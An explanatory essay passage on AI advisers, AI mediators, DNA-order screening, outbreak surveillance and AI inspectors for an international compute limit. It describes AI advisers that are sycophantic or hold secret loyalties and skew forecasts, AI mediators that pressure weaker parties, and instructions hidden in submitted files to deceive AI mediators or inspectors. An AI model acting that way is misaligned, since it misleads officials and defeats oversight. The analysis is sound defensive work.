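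Researchers can instead test forecasters on smaller events that resolve sooner. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate long-term risks to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist at 6%. Participants also answered near-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

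AI forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case, which works badly when the future breaks with the past. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts attribute the misses to one long run of bad luck. The misses still matter, because AI is one of the main things an adviser on extinction would need to forecast.

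Such an adviser may also have no reliable market prices to use when forecasting extinction. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but by its own account the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. No market offers a trustworthy price for human extinction, because nobody who bet on it could collect the winnings.

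Governments would mostly want to know what would happen if they adopted a particular policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions in about 2025, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a laboratory scare, and governments are 80% likely to ban a line of research after a scare and 10% likely otherwise. Without a ban, the chance of a disaster is 10% after a scare and 1% otherwise, and a ban halves it in both cases. An accurate forecaster would then give a 2.6% chance of disaster if governments ban the research and 1.2% if they don't, because bans are much more likely after a scare, when the risk is already higher. A minister who took these figures as the effect of a ban would think it roughly doubled the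 risk, although it halves it.

The forecaster could correct for this by asking separately about futures with and without a scare, and AI can work through far more such combinations than people can. But it is hard to know whether the AI has included the ones that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real events.

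An AI system can still produce a number. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania joined Metaculus's director of product on a livestream and tried out a tool that will forecast nearly anything. One of the questions was whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A percentage for that looks just like a percentage for next month's oil price. Testers can look for contradictions, since the chance of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than by 2100, but a consistent forecast may still be badly wrong. Forecasts of extinction are probably most useful for their reasoning, which people can check, and for identifying earlier warning signs that would appear in time to act.

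### AI as mediator

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted agreement is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a contested political question. One language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the statement with the best predicted ranking overall, the members criticised it, and the system revised it.

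The study had 5,734 participants. When a participant acting as human mediator also wrote a statement, the group preferred the AI's version 56% of the time. People rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their views tended to converge afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

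This is decent evidence that AI can summarise a disagreement in words that both sides accept. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were members of the public rather than professionals. The participants had little reason to lie, because endorsing a statement committed them to nothing. A government in arms talks has secrets to protect and may gain by exaggerating what it would lose. It might even try to hide instructions to the AI mediator in the documents it submits.

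A cleverer mediator cannot fully remove the incentive to exaggerate. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under standard assumptions, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between two parties who keep private what the deal is worth to them, unless somebody subsidises the deal or forces them into it. Suppose one state would end a weapons programme for some minimum payment, another would pay up to some maximum for it to end, and each figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 billion. A deal would benefit both states half the time, but the best procedure reaches one only when the maximum exceeds the minimum by at least $25 billion, which happens 28% of the time.

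The lost deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the two states still get about 84% of the possible benefit. That loss might be tolerable in trade, but if the weapons programme endangers everyone, the procedure could miss a deal worth only $10 billion to the two negotiators and vastly more to the rest of the world. The theorem also assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. Real negotiators overlook good bargains for simpler reasons, such as a lack of time, and AI could help a lot there by bringing more issues and countries into the deal.

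Finding words that people will accept is close to persuading them, which AI is also very good at. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The case that AI can persuade is stronger than the case that it can mediate, because this study compared AI with experts and the Habermas Machine study compared it with amateurs. A company that profits whenever its AI mediator closes a deal would have reason to let it put pressure on whichever side gives way more easily. The resulting agreement might look like common ground, and both sides might rate it highly.

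### Influence without authority

An AI adviser can steer decisions even when officials keep their formal powers. An official who follows a respected system can point to its record if the decision turns out badly, but will take the blame alone after wrongly overruling it. Forethought expects that consulting a sufficiently good forecaster would become almost mandatory. Whoever configures the system also decides which questions and scenarios it covers, and a minister is unlikely to choose an option the system never presents.

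A small bias can change a decision. Suppose that closing the airports would cost $10 billion and prevent an outbreak that would cost $200 billion. To minimise expected cost, a government should close them whenever the chance of the outbreak exceeds 5%. An adviser that calculates a 4% chance can therefore get the airports closed by reporting 6%. An auditor using a standard one-sided test would need the outcomes of about 770 comparable forecasts to have even an 80% chance of detecting this exaggeration. No country has had 770 comparable outbreaks, and an adviser with a secret loyalty could be honest about everything else. The bias might also be unintentional. AI systems can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear, so a minister who dislikes quarantines could end up with reassuring forecasts.

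Published track records are the most obvious safeguard. Forethought wants developers to show where their systems do well and badly, and to warn users who ask about a weak area. A single average score would hide those weak areas. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons, so a high overall score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2040.

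Testers can check an AI system for bias before the outcomes of its forecasts are known. Forethought proposes public comparisons of how reliably different AI systems avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation. A tester might give a system two descriptions of the same border dispute with the countries' names swapped, or ask the same question once as a worried official and once as a confident one. If the system's probability changes without good reason, that suggests bias or sycophancy. These tests would catch a general prejudice more easily than a loyalty that affects only one rare decision.

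Governments could also consult several suppliers. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, shows how this might work in public. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI companies beside those of human experts, with the AI systems' reasoning, so that readers can see where they disagree. Suppose each of three suppliers gives bad advice 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if four-fifths of each supplier's mistakes come from a flaw in an underlying model they all share, at least two will be wrong about 4% of the time, which is only slightly better than relying on one supplier.

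Shared flaws are a realistic worry, because most forecasting companies build on models from a few large developers. Adding suppliers does not automatically improve the advice. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 AI programs scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best programs alone. A government would do better with a few good systems built on different models, and some human forecasters who reach their own view before seeing the AI's. It would also need to know who else uses the same supplier, because a company that advised both sides in a dispute could learn both sides' plans and influence them both.

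## AI for detecting and blocking engineered pandemics

Anyone trying to engineer a pandemic virus will almost certainly need synthetic DNA, and the company that sells it can check the order before sending it. If that check fails and the virus starts to spread, health agencies may still find it in sewage, in samples from travellers or in reports of unusual illness. AI can help both to check orders and to detect outbreaks. Neither requires everyone to wear a camera, as Bostrom's panopticon would, so engineered pandemics are a good test of whether people can steer one technology without watching everybody who might misuse it.

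### Protective technology and central control

Differential technological development can shorten how long people are exposed to a danger. If a dangerous capability spreads widely in 2030 and a defence against it is ready only in 2034, people are exposed for four years. Bringing the defence forward by two years and delaying the danger by one would cut exposure to one year. Checks on DNA orders delay the danger, while vaccines, masks and cleaner air are defences.

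The idea does not specify who should control the protective technology, so it could include a worldwide surveillance network. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, ruled out such a network in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his version "d/acc", with "acc" for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive and decentralised. It favours defences that people can adopt without putting themselves under anyone's control. Buterin argues that easier defence would leave people with less need for a powerful protector, which they accept out of fear when attack is easy.

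Cleaner indoor air could slow a pandemic. If each infected person passes a virus to three others, on average five days later, infections grow from 1,000 to a million in about 31 days. If ventilation and germ-killing light halved transmission, the same growth would take about 85 days. Health agencies would gain nearly eight weeks without having to monitor anyone.

Such defences are less decentralised than they can seem. A landlord who cleans the air mostly protects other people, so governments might have to require clean air in building codes. Vaccines need factories, regulators and distribution, and low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Screening DNA orders is even less decentralised, because it lets suppliers and governments decide who may buy, although it applies only to people who order DNA and to what they order.

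### How a supplier checks an order

RAND, a research organisation, describes two kinds of check in *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), one on the customer and one on the sequence. A typical order goes through these steps:

1. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and affiliation, consults lists of people and organisations it may not sell to, and considers whether the order has a plausible scientific use.
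2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. If something does, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain the work or show that it has official approval.
4. The supplier then fills the order, changes it or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.

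The lists come mainly from governments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the American rules of 2024 required software to flag a sequence if its closest match was an agent on the federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For orders from abroad, the software also had to use the government's export control list. The rules exempted sequences that also occur unchanged in harmless organisms, since related microbes share many genes.

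AI has made the biggest difference to the customer check, which used to require someone to read publication records and university websites. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so the cost of the check would fall from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

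Comparing sequences does not necessarily require AI, and free tools can do it quickly. But independent tests have found that some suppliers' screening is inadequate, and most tools recognise threats by their similarity to known ones. Developers are now using AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do, so that the software could also flag dangerous sequences that do not resemble known threats.

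False alarms are a manageable problem here. The maker of one tool listed by the Johns Hopkins Center claims a false-positive rate below 2%. At 2%, a supplier with 100,000 harmless orders a year would have to review 2,000 of them. RAND assumes each flagged order costs €100, so the reviews would cost €200,000 a year, or €2 for each of the 100,000 orders. An innocent customer whose order is flagged has to answer questions about an experiment and may lose some time, whereas Bostrom's system could send the police to that person's home.

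A developer's own figure for its screening tool is weak evidence, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many dangerous orders the tool would miss. Independent testing has started. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, compared several tools on test sequences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tools' developers did not know which sequences were dangerous.

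### How many suppliers screen

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This is consistent with the figure from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. It has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the gene synthesis market. RAND traces the claim to 2009 and calls it unverified.

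Screening looks much less common when measured by the number of companies. RAND cites a 2026 map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries. Of those suppliers, 69 were known to screen and 16 were known not to, while the practices of most of the others were unknown. Both sets of figures could be right, because five large companies, all members of the consortium, have 45–50% of the world market by revenue. But someone planning harm can choose a small supplier, so the share of orders screened may be a poor guide to how much protection screening gives.

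IFP argues that screening can still work without covering every supplier. A buyer who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks being reported, and may be arrested or give up. The paper describes a model with these features, and a simplified version shows why coverage matters. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that a refusal ends the plot. If the buyer picks suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

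P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

With *e* at 90% and *r* assumed to be 50%, the results are:

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Going from 10% to 20% achieves little, which agrees with IFP's finding that patchy screening gives almost no protection. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies to screen and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if that target were met, the simplified buyer would succeed 44% of the time. IFP also counts people who never try because they fear being caught. Including them would improve the result, but nobody knows how many there are. If refusals never led to an arrest or discouraged anyone, *r* would be zero and a buyer who kept trying would always succeed eventually.

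The paper also recommends keeping it unclear which companies screen. This is hard to reconcile with a certification scheme, because honest customers need to know which suppliers they may use. A law covering every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

### Rules that cover some customers

Companies have little reason to screen voluntarily. They bear the cost, while the benefit goes to the people who avoid infection. Customers who dislike delays can move to a supplier that asks fewer questions. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues for making participation mandatory while improving the technology.

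The United States took a partial step towards mandatory DNA screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must use screening software verified by NIST. The rules take full effect in October 2027. NIST will test suppliers, which under the previous rules only had to declare that they complied. An institution can lose federal funding for up to five years, even over one researcher's violation.

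The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to join. A future president could also revise the policy. NIST's new duties depend on funding, which Drew Endy of Stanford University considers uncertain, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). A Senate bill would close much of the gap. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The House of Representatives has its own version, and neither bill is law yet.

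The European Union has no binding requirement either. The European Commission proposed one in its Biotech Act in December 2025, which was still under negotiation when RAND published its analysis. The proposal also covers machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is not mandatory, but IFP reports that the government has named mandatory screening a priority.

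RAND estimated the annual net benefits of three possible EU policies at €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for making screening a condition of research funding, and €4.6 billion for a universal requirement. It also estimated that the universal requirement would bring €6 of benefits for every €1 of cost. Together these figures imply a cost of about €0.9 billion a year, roughly as much as Europeans spend on synthetic DNA and RNA. RAND's costs include research that is delayed or moves abroad, and it thinks compliance may be much cheaper than it assumed. The benefits are harder to judge because they depend on the frequency and severity of disasters that have not happened. IFP says there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

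The main studies in favour of screening are also less independent of one another than they look. The IFP paper is by people who work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, and RAND's funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio. The studies' arguments may still be sound, but a government should want its own estimates.

National rules can affect other countries. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. IFP found at least one German company that had already started using a better tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the incentive works only on companies that want such customers, and about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China.

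### Looking for an outbreak

Screening cannot stop a virus that comes from nature, escapes from a laboratory or gets past the checks. Outbreak surveillance can still detect such a virus once it starts to spread, and it takes three main forms.

The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that gathers news stories, official notices and other public reports. Software translates them, removes duplicates and sorts them by disease and place. Human analysts look for anything unusual, such as several reports of severe pneumonia from one city, and WHO asks the government concerned to verify it. AI mainly allows a small team to cover far more languages and sources than it could read unaided.

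On 31 December 2019 the system picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. By then the first known patients had been ill for weeks. The system was quick once a report had been published, but it could not detect the outbreak before that. A "stealth" virus that spread for weeks without symptoms would produce no reports for it to detect during that time.

Testing wastewater can reveal a pathogen before anyone feels ill. A laboratory extracts genetic material from sewage and looks for pathogens. The cheapest tests look only for known targets, so detecting an engineered virus could require sequencing, which reads millions or billions of genetic fragments of every kind. Software matches the fragments to known organisms, and AI can help pick out sequences that look unfamiliar, seem to combine genetic material from unrelated organisms or become more common each week.

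This works only if the laboratory reads enough fragments. If one fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus and the laboratory reads a billion, it can expect to find about ten. If the virus is a hundred times rarer, the laboratory has only about a 10% chance of reading even one of its fragments, and AI cannot recognise a virus that is missing from the data.

Testing travellers can give earlier warning of a virus that is spreading abroad. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks arriving passengers for voluntary nasal swabs and tests wastewater from aircraft. In the winter of 2021–22, this programme found one Omicron lineage of the coronavirus about six weeks before anyone else reported it in North America. It was looking for variants of a virus scientists already knew, which is much easier than recognising a new virus.

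Delays matter because infections keep growing while the sample is in the laboratory. If an agency samples once a week and needs five days for the analysis, a result arrives on average 8.5 days after the virus becomes detectable. By then, the fast virus in the earlier example would have spread to 6.5 times as many people. With daily sampling and a two-day analysis, it would have spread to only 1.7 times as many. If cleaner air halved transmission, infections would only double over the same 8.5 days.

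A recent Ebola outbreak gives some idea of how long detection takes with ordinary methods. The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 4 September 2025, 15 days after the first known patient entered hospital. Ebola has alarming symptoms, and the country had experienced 15 previous outbreaks. An engineered virus might be unfamiliar and lack alarming symptoms. No surveillance system has ever faced an engineered pandemic, so the time needed to detect one has to be modelled.

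Surveillance also produces false alarms. If 200 sites each test once a week and 0.1% of tests wrongly detect a dangerous new virus, there will be about ten false alarms a year. Retesting can cheaply rule out most of them, but it may repeat an error caused by something like a contaminated sample. Officials who have seen ten false alarms may also respond too slowly to a real one.

### Who may see the data

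DNA orders can reveal a company's research plans, so customers have good reasons to keep them private. SecureDNA, a free screening service, says its encryption lets it check for known hazards without learning what the customer ordered. This is a narrow form of structured transparency, because the check answers only one yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the customer loses most of that privacy. Under the new American policy, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

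Better detection would require combining more of these records. IFP favours a shared credential, so that a scientist could prove she is legitimate once instead of at every company. This would save money and could reveal suspicious patterns that no single company can see. But the system could also become a central register of who does biology and with what materials, which would interest an intelligence service or a competitor.

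A city's wastewater mixes material from thousands of people, so a sample identifies nobody, but a sample from a single building is much less anonymous. Agencies can also use wastewater to measure drug use. Rules about where agencies may sample and what they may look for would therefore protect privacy better than a general promise to use the data for public health.

Governments may also be reluctant to share what they find. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A health ministry that expects similar bans has a reason to delay its report while it runs another test.

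### If everyone can make DNA at home

The argument for narrow monitoring works only if there are few places to monitor. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could add many more places to monitor. They are not yet common, but they are on track to spread and to make longer sequences.

The American policy moves the check into the machine, which may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Many colour photocopiers similarly block the copying of banknotes. This approach can work while a few manufacturers build all the machines. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, points out that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back older ones.

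If ten million machines were in use and 99.9% had working locks, 10,000 would lack them. Their owners would not have to place orders, so no supplier could refuse them and the police would have no record. In the earlier model, neither the share of companies that screen nor the fear of being reported would make any difference. Governments could then license every owner, inspect premises or track the chemicals the machines use. Each step would mean watching more people who had done nothing suspicious, and if the chemicals also became easy to make, governments would have little left to monitor except people's behaviour. Bostrom designed the panopticon for this type of vulnerability.

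Building a virus also takes laboratory skill, so cheap machines alone would not enable everyone to do it. In a randomised trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Those with access to mid-2025 AI models did not do substantially better on the whole process, but they did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help more, so the need for skill is a real barrier now but an unreliable one over the coming decades.

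Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio support screening, but concede in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that it may become less robust than they had hoped. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They are also starting to look at contract laboratories and other biological supplies, and at ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. These additions are sensible, but they show how monitoring tends to widen when a single checkpoint is no longer enough.

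Narrow monitoring is therefore enough only while the equipment remains scarce or its locks work. After that, Buterin's argument suggests, the need for more surveillance would depend on how well other defences could contain an outbreak. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness regardless, because they also help against natural pandemics.

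## AI for checking an international limit on AI development

An international limit on AI development would delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to control it. Most plans for a limit begin by counting advanced AI chips, because these are still scarce and training a leading AI system takes many thousands of them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets out a complete scheme. AI could do some of the checking, mainly by examining code and records that rival governments would not show to each other's officials.

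### Why the limit would start from chips

An AI system's abilities depend on its algorithms, its training data and its training compute, the amount of processing used to train it. People can copy and hide algorithms and data, but compute requires chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a narrow supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

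Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 of them per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one achieves 40% of that rate. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The number of chips a training run needs is its size divided by this figure. The table assumes the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 and a power draw of 700 watts per chip, excluding cooling.

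| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Price of the chips | Power the chips draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | 160,000 | $5 billion | 112 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | 0.22 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 3 | $100,000 | 0.002 megawatts |

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP is roughly the size of the largest that outside analysts have estimated for a model released in 2025. Its chips would draw as much power as a small city, and satellites could detect the substation, the transmission lines and the waste heat. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 320 chips would draw about as much power as a large supermarket, and the chips could fit in the back of a warehouse.

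Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A cheat willing to wait a year could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run with about 80 chips.

### Checking declared data centres

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind model, proposed an early scheme for checking training runs. It has three parts:

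1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the *weights* it is working on, the numbers that encode what an AI system has learned, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps the code, data and settings of every large run. Inspectors repeat part of the run and check that it produces the recorded weights.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the scheme.

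Inspectors could catch a large forbidden run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 160,000 of them for a forbidden run. If the record on any one of those chips would expose the run, checking 27 chips at random gives a 99% chance of catching it. If the run uses only 320 chips, inspectors would have to check more than 14,000 for the same chance, so a small run is hard to find even inside a known data centre.

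Shavit's method fails if the owner can make a chip record something false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore proposes six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and together the layers would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
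|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | One side may not trust the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts compare a site's measured activity with the work it has declared | The analysis has unsolved technical problems and needs separate, trusted computers |
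| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors could compare the power a site's chips draw with the power its declared work should need. Suppose the chips draw seven megawatts, but the declared work should need only five. The unexplained two megawatts could run about 2,900 H100s, so inspectors would ask what else the site is doing. A hidden run on 320 chips would add only about 0.2 megawatts, which might be within the margin of error.

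Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do. With 2025 algorithms, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Slow cables between chips would therefore let a company keep serving its customers but make it hard to train a new system.

Baker and colleagues give a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but only in outline. They expect that states could get round the three technical layers until research has advanced substantially, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing. Baker and colleagues also consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even if their methods work perfectly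 at that scale, they may not be enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Governments could start looking for undeclared chips in the sales records of chip makers and distributors. They could then look for unexplained electricity use, question the technicians who build data centres and visit suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to conceal a large data centre. AI could help compare records and satellite images from a whole country, but people would still have to visit the sites.

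Smuggling leaves gaps in the sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would allow more than 300 simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centres that inspectors could find in other ways, but a government that wanted a secret stock could start with smuggled chips.

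Whistleblowers are more useful against large projects than small ones. If each of 100 people on a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. With ten people, it is 18%. It is also about 18% with 100 people if the government chooses them for loyalty and each has only a 0.2% chance of reporting. Rewards and offers of asylum might raise these chances, but a government willing to punish informants' families could lower them.

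### An inspector that answers yes or no

Developers do not want foreign officials to read their code, and armed forces want it even less. An AI inspector could offer a form of structured transparency by reading everything and reporting only whether the developer had kept the rules. The process might work like this:

1. Two governments agree on an exact question, such as whether a run used any forbidden training method.
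2. They build a small computing cluster that both have examined and both guard.
3. The developer loads its code, data and logs onto the cluster, where the AI examines them and repeats parts of the run.
4. The AI answers yes or no, and the guards erase everything else.

Ordinary software can add up FLOP, but AI is more useful for questions that take judgement, such as whether an unfamiliar piece of code contains a forbidden method. A human expert could answer such questions too, but would remember the code afterwards.

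A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, while the weights of a leading model take up trillions of bits, so nobody could steal the model by asking questions. A single answer could still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a site designs missiles. Governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

Countries would also have to agree on who builds the AI inspector. If an American company trained it, Chinese officials might suspect it had a secret loyalty that made it overlook American violations. They could not rule this out by examining the model's weights, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from them. Each country could test the inspector on its own training runs, some permitted and some disguised violations, but as with an AI adviser, these tests could miss a loyalty that only rarely affected the inspector's behaviour.

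Each government could instead supply its own AI inspector for the shared cluster. If sanctions required both inspectors to report a violation, either country could protect itself with a biased inspector, but if one report were enough, either could make false accusations. A better rule would have human experts investigate only the question on which the inspectors disagree. This reduces the need to trust either machine but brings back some of the human access that the machines were supposed to replace.

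The developer could also try to deceive the inspector by hiding instructions in its files or preparing data that makes a false account of the run look correct. Baker and colleagues list detecting such deception as an unsolved problem. A government deciding whether to impose sanctions, or even to attack a data centre, will also want evidence, which an inspector that reveals only its verdict cannot provide. The verdict is therefore probably most useful for deciding where people should look next.

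### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23. The 10^24 limit is low by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4×10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues call the figures their best guesses and say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They chose low numbers because a limit set too high could be fatal.

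Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 32 chips for 90 days. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Before starting, the university would have to give inspectors supervised access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body that runs the inspections could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities.

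Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, assuming faster, lower-precision arithmetic than in the table of training runs. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every larger cluster, but in their own timetable, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register the smallest of these only in the second year.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

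Any member country could ask for a *challenge inspection*, an unscheduled visit to a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But that decision would also require consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The veto is less harmful because each would spy on the other, but the agreement would then rely on spying most heavily in the two countries most able to break it.

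Enforcement would begin with trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not keep any territory it took. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its larger clusters, and it could still face an attack afterwards.

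### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the abilities that now take 5×10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 after

ln 500 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

Something that now needs 160,000 chips would then need 320. To keep preventing the same abilities, the agreement would have to lower its limit from 10^24 to about 10^23 within two years and to 10^22 in a little over four. By then inspectors would be looking for clusters of three chips, and some years later for ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models saved about as much compute as two average years of progress.

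The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, or the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specific uses would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

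Slowing research would help even if some continued. If compute needs fell by a third each year instead of by two-thirds, the hundredfold drop from 10^24 to 10^22 would take over eleven years. A research ban, however, is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could interview and track. But millions of people know the basics, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that such efforts may escape notice.

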